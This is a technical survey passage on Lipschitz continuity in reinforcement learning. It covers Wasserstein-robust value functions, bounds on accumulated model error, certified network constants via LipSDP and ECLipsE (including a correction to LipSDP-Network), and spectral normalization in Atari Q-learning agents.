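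The exponent for γL_P above 1 follows from a short calculation. Two trajectories that start d apart are at most L_P^t d apart after t steps, but because rewards are bounded, the difference in reward can't exceed the reward's full range. The bound reaches that range after about log(1/d) / log(L_P) steps, by which time discounting has scaled later rewards by roughly d raised to the power log(1/γ) / log(L_P). With γ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.58 for L_P = 1.2 and 0.152 for the doubling map.

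A Hölder condition also gives a worst-case bound. By Jensen's inequality, the average of d^α is at most the average distance raised to the power α, so expected value can fall by at most Cε^α over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. For the doubling map with ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.50, half the range of V. It is finite, unlike the Lipschitz bound, but halving it requires a radius almost a hundred times smaller.

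What does this mean for a Q-network? A network built from ordinary layers has a finite constant whatever function it is trained on, so its own Lipschitz penalty is always finite. But the penalty bounds the worst case of the network's output. To get a bound for the true value, one must also subtract the largest error η of the network:

E_P[V] ≥ E_P̂[V̂] − εL − η,

where V̂ is the network's estimate and L its constant. For the doubling map, η can't be small unless L is large, and a network with L = 10 must be wrong by at least 0.20 somewhere near 0.

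### How Wasserstein robustness restores the constant

The main theorem of Wang and Blanchet is that this problem disappears once the agent plans for the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. For any radius ε above 0, Lipschitz rewards and transitions give a locally Lipschitz robust value function, even if γL_P is above 1. Their theorem also covers unbounded spaces, where the constants may grow with distance from a reference point. If rewards are non-negative and r + γV never exceeds B, the bound for a W1 ball simplifies to

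L ≤ L_r + L_P B / ε.

The proof compares two states x and y. Their nominal next-state distributions are at most ρ = L_P d(x, y) apart. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within ε of the one for x is within ε + ρ of the one for y, so an adversary at y with budget ε + ρ can choose any distribution available to an adversary at x with budget ε. The worst case at y with the larger budget is therefore no better than the worst case at x with budget ε, apart from a difference in reward of at most L_r d(x, y).

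It remains to bound how much enlarging the ball by ρ can lower the worst-case expectation. In the exact dual, the multiplier λ on distance is at most B/ε, so the drop is at most Bρ/ε. This is plausible because the worst-case expectation is a convex function of the radius that starts no higher than B and never drops below 0. A convex curve falls most steeply at the start, so if it were still falling faster than B/ε at radius ε, it would already have fallen by more than B.

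Together, the two steps show that the robust values at x and y differ by at most (L_r + L_P B/ε) d(x, y). This bound depends on the size of the previous guess but not on its Lipschitz constant, so repeated robust updates can't build up an infinite slope. In the ordinary update, the old constant comes back multiplied by γL_P, which is why the slope grows without limit in the doubling map.

A Wasserstein ball smooths the value function because the inner minimum in the exact dual never changes by more than λ per unit of distance, however steep v is. A Kullback-Leibler ball does not smooth it here, because the doubling map's prediction is deterministic and a Kullback-Leibler ball around a deterministic prediction contains only that prediction. The value function therefore remains x^α at any radius.

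Wang and Blanchet prove a similar theorem for an adversary that perturbs the noise in the dynamics instead of the next state. The next state is f(x, a, w), where w is random noise, and the adversary can choose any noise distribution within ε of the nominal one. This version needs an extra condition, and it is sufficient that any next state reachable from x can also be reached from a nearby state y by changing w a little. Dynamics such as 2x + w meet this condition because a change in w can cancel the doubled difference between x and y. The doubling map without noise fails it because the adversary has nothing to perturb.

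### The penalty when the radius is small

The bound on L grows as 1/ε, and this has an awkward consequence for the Lipschitz penalty, which Wang and Blanchet don't discuss. Multiplying their bound by ε gives

εL ≤ εL_r + L_P B.

As ε shrinks, the right-hand side approaches L_P B rather than 0. For the doubling map, L_P B is 2, which is twice the largest possible value, so the guaranteed penalty is useless at every radius.

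Of course, the right-hand side is only an upper bound, and the true penalty might still vanish. For the doubling map one can work it out exactly. Suppose x is at most ε. The next state would be 2x, and the adversary can afford to pull it back to x. It can do this at every step, so an agent that starts within ε of 0 never escapes and has a robust value of 0. From any larger x, the adversary does best by moving a share of the probability down to ε and leaving the rest at f(x). The resulting robust value function is zero up to ε, rises most steeply just above ε, and then flattens out. At γ = 0.9:

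| Radius ε | L of the robust value function | Penalty εL | Bound on εL from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 7.0 | 0.44 | 2.02 |
| 1/128 | 58 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 1/1,024 | 354 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 127,000 | 0.12 | 2.00 |

The penalty does go to 0 here as the radius shrinks, but so slowly that cutting the radius from 1/16 to 1/1,024 barely reduces it. It is also far too large for most states. With the agent at 1 and a radius of 1/1,024, an adversary can lower the expected next value by about 0.001, but the penalty is 0.35. The function is steepest near 0, and a single global L uses that steepness to set the penalty for every state.

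None of this happens when γL_P is below 1. The minimum over y in the dual never increases a function's Lipschitz constant, so the robust value function's constant is also at most the classical bound L_r/(1 − γL_P), and the penalty shrinks in proportion to ε.

### How one-step errors accumulate

The same constants determine what happens to a model error over many steps. Asadi and colleagues consider a learned model whose next-state distribution is always within W1 distance ε of the true one. They treat a random transition as a random choice among deterministic maps, and measure the smoothness of the model by the largest Lipschitz constant among those maps. Let K be the smaller of this number and the Lipschitz constant of the true transitions. For any fixed sequence of n actions, the predicted and the true distribution of the final state are then at most

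ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

apart. The proof goes one step at a time. Whatever error has built up so far grows by at most a factor of K, and the new step adds at most ε. With ε = 0.1 metres, the bound on the error after 20 steps is 0.9 metres for K = 0.9, 2.0 metres for K = 1, 3.3 metres for K = 1.05 and 18.7 metres for K = 1.2. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

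A smooth model of a rough environment tends to have a large one-step error, so its errors can be large even though K, the smaller of two constants, is small. In the doubling map, the next state rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2. A model with a constant of 1.1 can rise by at most 0.55 over that range, so it must be off by at least 0.225 somewhere.

Discounting the errors and adding them up gives a bound on the difference between the values under the two laws:

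γL_r ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

For L_r = 1, γ = 0.9, K = 1.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 16.4. This is substantial but still informative on a 10-metre track where rewards range from 0 to 10 and returns from 0 to 100. When K = L_P, substituting the classical constant into the previous section's multi-step bound, γεL/(1 − γ), gives the same formula.

Asadi and colleagues proved this for a process with a single action. In *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity*, Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024) give the same formula for optimal values with many actions, using the constants of the true process. They work with costs instead of rewards, and call a process Wasserstein regular if its costs and transitions are Lipschitz and γL_P < 1. For the long-run average cost, which does not discount later errors, they need the stricter condition L_P < 1, and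 the constant becomes L_r/(1 − L_P).

W1 error predicts value error well only if nearby states have similar values. Asadi and colleagues tested this on randomly generated ten-state processes and models. When each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, a model's W1 error correlated strongly with its error in predicted value. When rewards were random, W1 had no advantage over KL divergence or total variation, which both ignore how far apart outcomes are.

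A robust agent pays for its caution whenever the true law is milder than the worst case. Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, bound this gap between the optimal value under the true law and the robust value. If the true law is at the centre of the ball, their bound is a double series that sums to

L_r ε(1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)).

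The bound has 1 + γ where the previous formula has γ because the reward can depend on the next state, so the adversary can lower the reward too. With the same numbers as before, the bound is 34.5. If the true law is known only to lie in the ball, the bound doubles, since the true law and the worst one can be on opposite sides of the centre, 2ε apart. The bound doesn't depend on the number of state or action dimensions, but it requires the true law to satisfy γL_P < 1, which excludes the doubling map.

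In their example, an agent tosses ten fair coins at each step and may bet one dollar on whether the next toss will show more or fewer heads than the last one. The next toss doesn't depend on the current state, so L_P = 0. The reward has L_r = 1, and with a discount factor of 0.45 the bound is 2.64ε. An agent that has just seen five heads can expect to win only 0.38 dollars in total under the true law. Since it can always decline to bet, its robust value is never negative, so the gap between the true and robust values can't exceed 0.38. The bound is therefore uninformative once ε is larger than about 0.15 heads. For an agent that has just seen no heads, whose expected winnings are 1.38 dollars, the bound becomes uninformative when ε exceeds about 0.52.

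The quantity that matters most in practice is how much reward an agent loses by choosing its policy with the wrong model. Zhou and colleagues bound this loss in several ways. With correct rewards and a transition law that is off by at most ε, two of their bounds are

2γεL̂ / (1 − γ) and 2γεL / (1 − γ)²,

where L̂ is the Lipschitz constant of the optimal value function in the estimated model and L is the constant of the true one. If both constants are 18.2, and γ and ε are as before, the bounds are 33 and 327. On the 10-metre track, the second exceeds any possible loss.

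The bound with L̂ also needs no assumptions about the true value function, so it holds even when that function is as steep as the one in the doubling-map example. Zhou and colleagues point out that the bound allows a Lipschitz approximation of a non-Lipschitz model. The chosen policy may even be discontinuous. The bound does require a number for L̂, but this is easier to get than L because L̂ is the Lipschitz constant of a function that the agent has computed.

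## LipSDP: computing a certified constant for a trained network

A network's exact Lipschitz constant is practical to compute only for small networks, even when every weight is known. Certified constants are easier to compute, but the methods differ widely in how much they overestimate the true value and how large a network they can handle.

### The product of the spectral norms

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector. An activation function then transforms each coordinate, or neuron, separately. The most common activation is relu(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

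Adding a fixed vector doesn't change the distance between two inputs, and relu never increases it. Only the matrices can stretch distances, each by at most its spectral norm, so the product of the spectral norms is a certified Lipschitz constant. This product takes so little computation that training algorithms can limit it at every step, as spectral normalization does. But it is usually much too large, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the trivial bound.

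A network with two neurons shows why:

relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|.

The first matrix, A, turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. The second, B, adds the two neurons' outputs, which stretches the direction (1, 1) by √2. The product of the norms is therefore 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

The product would be exact if A's output pointed in the direction that B stretches most. Here A only produces multiples of (1, −1), which B would cancel to 0 if relu didn't switch off one of the two neurons. The product doesn't account for the direction of A's output or the effect of relu, and the error compounds with depth. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, but the product of their norms is 1,024. With a radius of 0.4, the Lipschitz penalty would be about 410 instead of 0.4.

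### How LipSDP works

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which bounds the whole network at once instead of one layer at a time. It starts from a limit on the slope of the activation function. A line between any two points on the curve of relu has a slope between 0 and 1, and the same is true of tanh, another common activation. If a neuron's input changes by u, its output therefore changes by some h between 0 and u, which one can write as a single quadratic constraint:

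h(u − h) ≥ 0.

For slopes between α and β, the constraint is (h − αu)(βu − h) ≥ 0. A narrower range of slopes gives a better bound. For example, Fazlyab and colleagues use α = 0 and β = 1 for the sigmoid, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues note in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that its slope never exceeds 1/4.

Now let the input of the two-neuron network change by d. The neurons' inputs change by d and −d, their outputs change by h₁ and h₂, and the network's output changes by h₁ + h₂. To prove that L is a valid constant, one has to show that (h₁ + h₂)² is at most L²d² whenever both constraints hold. LipSDP does this with one non-negative multiplier per neuron, t₁ and t₂. It looks for values that make

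(h₁ + h₂)² − L²d² + 2t₁h₁(d − h₁) + 2t₂h₂(−d − h₂) ≤ 0

for all numbers d, h₁ and h₂, including combinations that the network can't produce. For combinations that it can produce, the last two terms are at least 0, so the first two must sum to at most 0, which is the claim.

With t₁ = t₂ = 1 and L = 1, the left-hand side simplifies to −(d − h₁ + h₂)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore certifies a constant of 1, and no valid bound could be lower.

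For larger networks one needs matrices. With one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output) and slopes between 0 and 1, the condition is

| | Input change | Change in neuron outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Input change** | −L² I | AᵀT |
| **Change in neuron outputs** | TA | BᵀB − 2T |

⪯ 0,

where T is a diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. The sign ⪯ 0 means that the matrix is negative semidefinite: multiplying it on both sides by the same vector never gives a positive number. For the two-neuron example the matrix has the rows (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), and its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0.

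The unknowns L² and T appear only linearly in this matrix, so minimizing L² is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose global minimum solvers can find. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that the inequality always has a solution. With one hidden layer, setting every multiplier to the square of B's spectral norm satisfies the inequality for L equal to the product of the two norms, so the optimum can't be larger than the product bound. In deeper networks, each hidden layer adds its own rows, columns and multipliers.

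A Q-network has one output per action, and the penalty needs a constant that holds for each output separately. One can run LipSDP once per action, keeping only that action's row of the last weight matrix, and take the largest result. Running it once on the whole output vector is also valid but can give a larger constant than necessary. If four outputs always change by the same amount, the vector changes by twice that amount in Euclidean norm.

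LipSDP isn't always exact. Changing one sign in the example gives

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x,

whose constant is again 1, but LipSDP returns 2, no better than the product. Its constraints limit each neuron's slope without linking one neuron to another. They allow both neurons to have slope 1 at the same time, which would change the output by 2d. In the real network, one neuron is off whenever the other is on.

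### The correction: multipliers must be diagonal

Fazlyab and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost information. Since all the neurons apply the same function, the slope limit also holds between neurons. If two of them receive different inputs, their outputs differ by between 0 and the difference in inputs. Their most accurate variant, LipSDP-Network, adds a constraint for every pair of neurons, which puts non-zero entries off the diagonal of T.

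Pauli and colleagues showed that these extra constraints are false. The proof of LipSDP compares two inputs to the network, so its constraints must hold for changes in the neurons, whereas the slope limit between neurons concerns their values at one moment. Suppose the first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. With relu, the first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1. The changes in input differ by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the changes in output differ by 0 − 1 = −1, which isn't between 0 and 0.5. (Pauli and colleagues print −2 for the resulting quadratic expression. It should be −3, but only the sign matters.)

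The original proof misapplies a lemma that requires all neurons to share one function. Before applying it, the proof shifts each neuron's activation function so that the origin lies at the neuron's current input. Because those inputs differ, the shifted functions differ too.

Pauli and colleagues also gave a small network for which the resulting bound is wrong:

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2 the network closely follows the cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons' inputs always change by the same amount. The false constraint forces their outputs to do the same, so the difference between the outputs would never change. LipSDP-Network therefore certifies every positive L, however small. A robust agent using this bound would apply a Lipschitz penalty of practically zero to a function that does change. With diagonal multipliers, LipSDP gives a bound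 of 1 for this network, which is valid and only slightly too high.

The other two variants use diagonal multipliers and remain valid. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which is faster but can be less accurate.

The error still appears in work published after it was corrected. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) takes its set of multipliers from the original lemma. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones and adds a parameter that tightens the estimate. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), the bound is valid only when that parameter is zero. Anyone who uses existing code for a safety guarantee should check that T is diagonal.

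### Run times and tightness in the original experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP in MATLAB on a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. These are their times for the two valid variants:

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 1,500 neurons | 82 s | 59 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
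| 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 87 s | 26 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split | 708 s | 216 s |

Doubling the width of a single layer from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons made LipSDP-Neuron nine times slower. The deepest network had 50,000 neurons and took no longer than the single layer of 3,000, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split it into blocks of five layers, bounded each block separately and multiplied the results. Multiplying reintroduces the looseness of the product bound wherever the network is cut. A 500-layer network has 100 blocks, and if each block's constant were 5 per cent too high, the product would be about 130 times too high.

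To test how tight the bounds were, they trained networks with five hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, with a test accuracy above 97 per cent. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than two earlier methods, CPLip and SeqLip. They also compared its bound with the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, which would be the network's constant if every neuron had slope 1. The two values were close, and they concluded that the bound nearly equalled the true constant.

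That conclusion requires the number they call a lower bound on the true constant to be one, and for ReLU networks it may not be. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the product of the two weight matrices is 2, although the true constant is 1. LipSDP also returns 2, so the two numbers agree but are both double the true constant. The MNIST comparison does show that LipSDP came close to the best bound available to a method that lets each neuron's slope vary independently.

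The experiments also suggest a tradeoff between a low constant and accuracy. When Fazlyab and colleagues increased the strength of two training methods designed to resist small changes to the input, both the certified constant and test accuracy fell. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 neurons.

Pauli and colleagues enforce the LipSDP inequality during training, so that the weights satisfy a chosen bound throughout. They keep T fixed, which makes the bound looser but the problem easier to solve. They too report that a tighter upper limit on L generally gives a worse fit to the data.

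### Faster methods for deep networks

LipSDP's computation time comes from solving one large matrix inequality for the whole network. Most of the matrix's entries are zero, because each layer's constraints involve only that layer and the one before it. ECLipsE, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, uses this structure to eliminate one layer at a time, as in solving a system of equations by substitution. The large matrix satisfies the inequality exactly when a series of small matrices, one per layer, all do.

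For given multipliers, this decomposition loses nothing. ECLipsE does lose a little accuracy when it chooses the multipliers, because it fixes them layer by layer, looking only one layer ahead. It solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces that program with a formula that doesn't look ahead at all. On the two small networks, the methods give:

| Certified constant | relu(x) + relu(−x) | relu(x) − relu(−x) |
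|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 2 |
| ECLipsE | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 2 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 |

For a network with n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani report that computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for the other two.

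The tests used networks with random weights. With 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute time limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. Both new methods finished, and their bounds were close to those of their LipSDP counterparts where these were available. CPLip gave the tightest bounds on small networks but couldn't handle more than 20 layers. Another method, LipDiff, reformulates LipSDP to run on graphics processors. On 50-layer networks, it returned constants 10,000 to a million times larger than the product bound.

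ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds on the largest network, which had 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, and didn't need to split it into blocks. That network has as many neurons as the largest one Fazlyab and colleagues tried, but its layers are much wider. ECLipsE itself exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers were 300 neurons wide.

Tests on random weights are little help in judging how tight the bounds are for a trained Q-network. A test on MNIST is closer to that case. It used networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, and all the methods gave very similar bounds. For a shallow network of this size, the choice of method mainly affects the run time. Run time matters most when the penalty is part of training, because the constant is out of date as soon as the weights change. *Path Planning Using Wassertein Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Alptürk and Renganathan, 2022) trains a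 robot path planner with such a penalty.

More recent work has improved the trade-off without removing it. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews attempts to speed up LipSDP by splitting it into smaller programs or by using first-order solvers, which take many gradient steps that each require little computation. It concludes that these methods still scale much worse than the product bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE's memory use doesn't grow with depth, and that newer variants are often tighter than ECLipsE-Fast.

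A semidefinite solver works with finite precision, so it may return multipliers that slightly violate the inequality. Unless the inequality is checked afterward, the result is only an estimate. The algorithm in Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, checks it again after solving each layer's program and switches to a simpler variant if the check fails.

### Why exact computation is hard

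Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network requires knowing which neurons can be on at the same time. In any region where no neuron switches, the network is linear, and its constant there is the spectral norm of one matrix. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable on-off patterns, about 10³⁰ for a hundred neurons, and not all of them occur. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) has four conceivable patterns, but the one with both neurons on, which would give a constant of 2, never occurs.

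Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with two layers. Their AutoLip method computes an upper bound for any function that software can differentiate automatically. Their second method, SeqLip, splits the problem with a singular value decomposition, which separates a matrix into directions and the amount it stretches each one, and then searches for the neuron slopes that stretch the input most. An exact search is also too hard, so SeqLip searches greedily and can miss the maximum. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that its result may be too low, and Xu and Sivaranjani left it out of their 2024 comparison for this reason.

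Other methods find the exact constant, but their run time can grow exponentially. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) used mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks, representing each neuron's on-off state with a binary variable. Branch-and-bound methods divide the inputs into regions, bound the constant in each, and discard regions whose upper bound is below a value already found elsewhere. If the search stops early, the largest remaining upper bound is still a valid certificate, and running the search longer tightens it.

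Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) instead wrote the constant as the maximum of a polynomial. Computing that maximum is also NP-hard, but a series of easier relaxations gives upper bounds on it. Their method measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, whereas LipSDP uses Euclidean distance.

The distance used to define the Lipschitz constant has to match the distance in the Wasserstein ball. Fazlyab and colleagues convert a Euclidean constant into one valid for the largest-coordinate distance by multiplying it by √n, where n is the number of coordinates in the state. For a robot with 16 sensor readings, this conversion alone can quadruple the penalty. A method that works directly with the right distance avoids this increase.

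### Local constants

A local constant covers only inputs from a chosen region, so it can be much smaller than the global one. If x lies between 2 and 4, the first neuron of relu(x) − relu(−x) is on and the second is off. The network is then linear with a constant of exactly 1, whereas LipSDP gives 2 for all inputs.

Bound propagation finds such cases automatically. It starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron can receive. A relu neuron whose range is entirely positive has slope 1, and one whose range is entirely negative has slope 0. The slope remains uncertain only for neurons whose range includes 0.

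ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines this idea with the semidefinite method. The region is a ball around a chosen input. For each neuron, the algorithm computes the neuron's input at the centre of the ball and a certified constant for the part of the network up to that neuron. Within the ball, the neuron's input can differ from its central value by at most the constant times the radius, which narrows the range of slopes its activation function can have. The algorithm uses these narrower ranges when it analyses the next layer. If all the slopes in a layer are fixed, the layer is linear, and the algorithm merges it with the next one.

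Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on 20 random networks, each with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, and report significantly tighter bounds than global methods give. As they shrank the region, the certified constant approached the spectral norm of the network's derivative at the centre. That norm is a lower bound on the true local constant, so the certified constant is nearly tight for very small regions.

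For a W1 ball, a robust agent can't use a local constant that holds only within ε of the predicted next state, because the adversary can move some of the probability much further. In the ramp example, the local constant between 8 and 10 metres is 0. For a robot at 9 metres with ε = 0.4, that constant would give a lower bound of 1.00, which is above the exact worst case of 0.92.

The region therefore has to contain every state to which the adversary could move probability. If the robot can't leave a 10-metre track, a constant for the whole track is enough, and it may be smaller than the constant for all real numbers. The difference depends on how many neurons stay on or off throughout the track. A W∞ ball of radius ε rules out moves longer than ε, so a region of that radius around each predicted state is enough.

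### Estimates from sampled gradients

The fastest way to estimate a local constant is to compute the network's gradient at many random points and take the largest norm. No gradient norm can exceed the true constant, so this gives a lower bound. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, refines the estimate by applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the sampled gradients. It runs on large networks but, as Fazlyab and colleagues note, doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

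Sampling misses steep slopes when they occupy little space. On the 10-metre track with the millimetre-wide ramp, where L is 1,000, a random point lands on the ramp with probability 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 points, there is a 90 per cent chance that none land on the ramp, and the largest sampled gradient is then 0. An agent that used 0 as its L would subtract no penalty, and its supposed lower bound would be above the true worst case.

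A sampled estimate is still useful alongside a certified constant. If the largest gradient found is 4 and the certified constant is 5, the true constant lies between them, and a tighter certificate could reduce the penalty by at most a fifth. If the certified constant is 500, either the certificate is very loose or the sampling missed much larger gradients, and more sampling alone can't determine which.

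### Convolutional and attention layers

Agents that learn from camera images usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Such a layer is linear, so LipSDP and ECLipsE can treat it as an ordinary weight matrix. But the matrix is very large. A layer with 16 channels of 20 × 20 positions has 6,400 neurons, more than twice the width of the largest layer in the original LipSDP experiments. Xu and Sivaranjani cite newer methods that give each convolutional layer its own smaller matrix inequality.

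Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are a more basic problem because they have no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens and, for each token, outputs a weighted average over the sequence. No global constant exists because the weights depend on products between tokens.

Two tokens, s and t, with one coordinate each are enough to show this. Suppose the output for the first token is the average of s and t, with weights proportional to exp(s²) and exp(st). At s = 0 both weights are 1/2, and the output changes with s at a rate of 1/2 + t²/4. This rate is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100, and it grows without bound as t increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every t.

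Limiting the size of the tokens makes the constant finite again, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this limit is not very restrictive in practice. Nor is a limit on input size very restrictive for a robot whose sensors have a fixed range. But the constant also grows with sequence length. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that it scales with the square root of the number of tokens.

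*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the attention step using the norms of the query, key and value vectors that an attention layer computes for each token. The bound is 1 if all three norms are at most 1. Otherwise it can grow with the norm of the value vectors times the larger of the query and key norms. Bounding a whole transformer then requires combining the constants of its layers, which brings back the compounding error of the product bound.

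Layer normalization, another standard part of a transformer, rescales each token to a fixed variance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on networks with built-in certificates, notes that the slope of this operation grows without limit as the token's variance approaches 0, while *Semantic Smoothing* treats the operation as Lipschitz. Both can be right, because software usually adds a small number to the variance before taking the square root and dividing by it, which keeps the slope bounded. When that number is 0.00001, a common choice, the Lipschitz constant can still be in the hundreds for a single layer.

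Several groups have changed the architecture instead, replacing the product between tokens with a negative squared distance or a scaled cosine similarity, and normalization with simple centring. *Lipschitz Thinking* finds these designs better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. It reports no known transformer with certificates for input changes as large as those convolutional networks can handle.

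## Spectral normalization: limiting the constant during training

LipSDP computes a certified Lipschitz constant for a network after training. Another approach is to choose a limit first and build the network so that its constant can never exceed that limit during training. The most widely used method is spectral normalization, which Miyato and co-authors introduced in 2018 to stabilize the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones.

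### Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm

Spectral normalization divides a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm every time the network uses the layer. The layer's outputs for any two inputs are then no farther apart than the inputs.

Computing the norm exactly at every training step would take too long, so *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by power iteration. Each round multiplies a vector u by W, rescales the result to length 1, and multiplies that by the transpose of W. The length of the final vector is the estimate, and its direction is the next u. The first u can be any vector, and each round turns u further towards the direction that W stretches most.

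The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), for example, has spectral norm 3. If u starts in the direction (1, 1), the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. The algorithm keeps u from one training step to the next, and because the weights change little in between, one round per step is usually enough to keep the estimate accurate. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) also found a single round fairly accurate for networks that control walking robots.

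The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the normalized matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. In the example, the norm is 3/2.86 ≈ 1.05 after one round. Anyone who needs a certificate should compute the exact norms after training.

Normalizing every layer of a ReLU network gives it a certified Lipschitz constant of 1, by the product bound. Multiplying the output by L changes this constant to L. A softer version rescales W only when its norm exceeds a cap λ, reducing the norm to λ. With n layers, the constant is then at most λⁿ. Leaving even one layer uncapped removes the guarantee, because that layer's norm can grow without limit.

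The method also restricts the slope more than its limit requires. In the two-neuron network for |x| from the previous section, both matrices have norm √2. Dividing each by √2 turns the output into |x|/2, so the network has a true constant of 0.5 and a certified constant of 1. Gogianu and colleagues cite Huster and co-authors (2018) and Anil and co-authors (2019) for the general result that normalizing every layer reduces the range of functions a relu network can express.

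### Atari scores with one normalized layer

Gogianu and colleagues first tried normalizing every layer of a Q-network for Atari games, and the agent performed worse. They had expected this, since the true Q-function need not be smooth. In Pong, a wrong move matters a lot when the ball is close to the paddle and hardly at all a moment earlier, although the two screens look almost the same.

They then normalized only the layer before the output, which has the most weights in the standard network. They tested this on deep Q-learning with the Adam optimizer and on C51, an agent that predicts a distribution of returns instead of their average. The scores below cover 54 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. Rainbow, included for comparison, combines C51 with five other improvements to the learning algorithm.

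| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 358 | 119 |
| Deep Q-learning, one layer normalized | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51, one layer normalized | 1,073 | 248 |
| Rainbow | 855 | 227 |

The median score is probably a better guide than the mean, which a few games with very high scores can dominate. The median rose by about half for deep Q-learning and about a third for C51, even though Gogianu and colleagues kept hyperparameters that others had tuned for the unnormalized agents. Normalization lowered the score in 3 of the 54 games for deep Q-learning and in 11 for C51.

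To test whether the agents improved because their value functions became smoother, Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. For each agent, they recorded the largest gradient of any Q-value with respect to the state over 100,000 steps of play. Normalized networks were often steeper than unnormalized ones, presumably because the layers left unnormalized were free to grow. Flatter networks tended to score higher, but the rank correlation between steepness and score was weak, between −0.13 and −0.20 in three games and −0.45 in Space Invaders.

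A second experiment separated the two explanations more directly. Gogianu and colleagues put no limit on the network's slope and divided only its gradients by the spectral norms that normalization would have used. This recovered the gain on MinAtar. It worked even when they used the norms of all the hidden layers, where spectral normalization itself failed to train.

The likely reason is how Adam chooses its step size. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant c. If c were zero, dividing every gradient by ρ would leave this ratio unchanged. Since c is above zero, dividing the gradients by ρ has the same effect as multiplying c by ρ.

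Gogianu and colleagues set c to 0.0003125. A weight with steady gradients of about 0.001 then moves by 0.76 times the learning rate at each step, and a weight with gradients of 0.0001 moves by 0.24 times. With ρ = 10, these factors fall to 0.24 and 0.03. Steps shrink most for weights with small gradients, which brings Adam closer to ordinary gradient descent. The effect gets stronger as the spectral norms grow during training. Multiplying c by the norms gave similar results to dividing the gradients by them.

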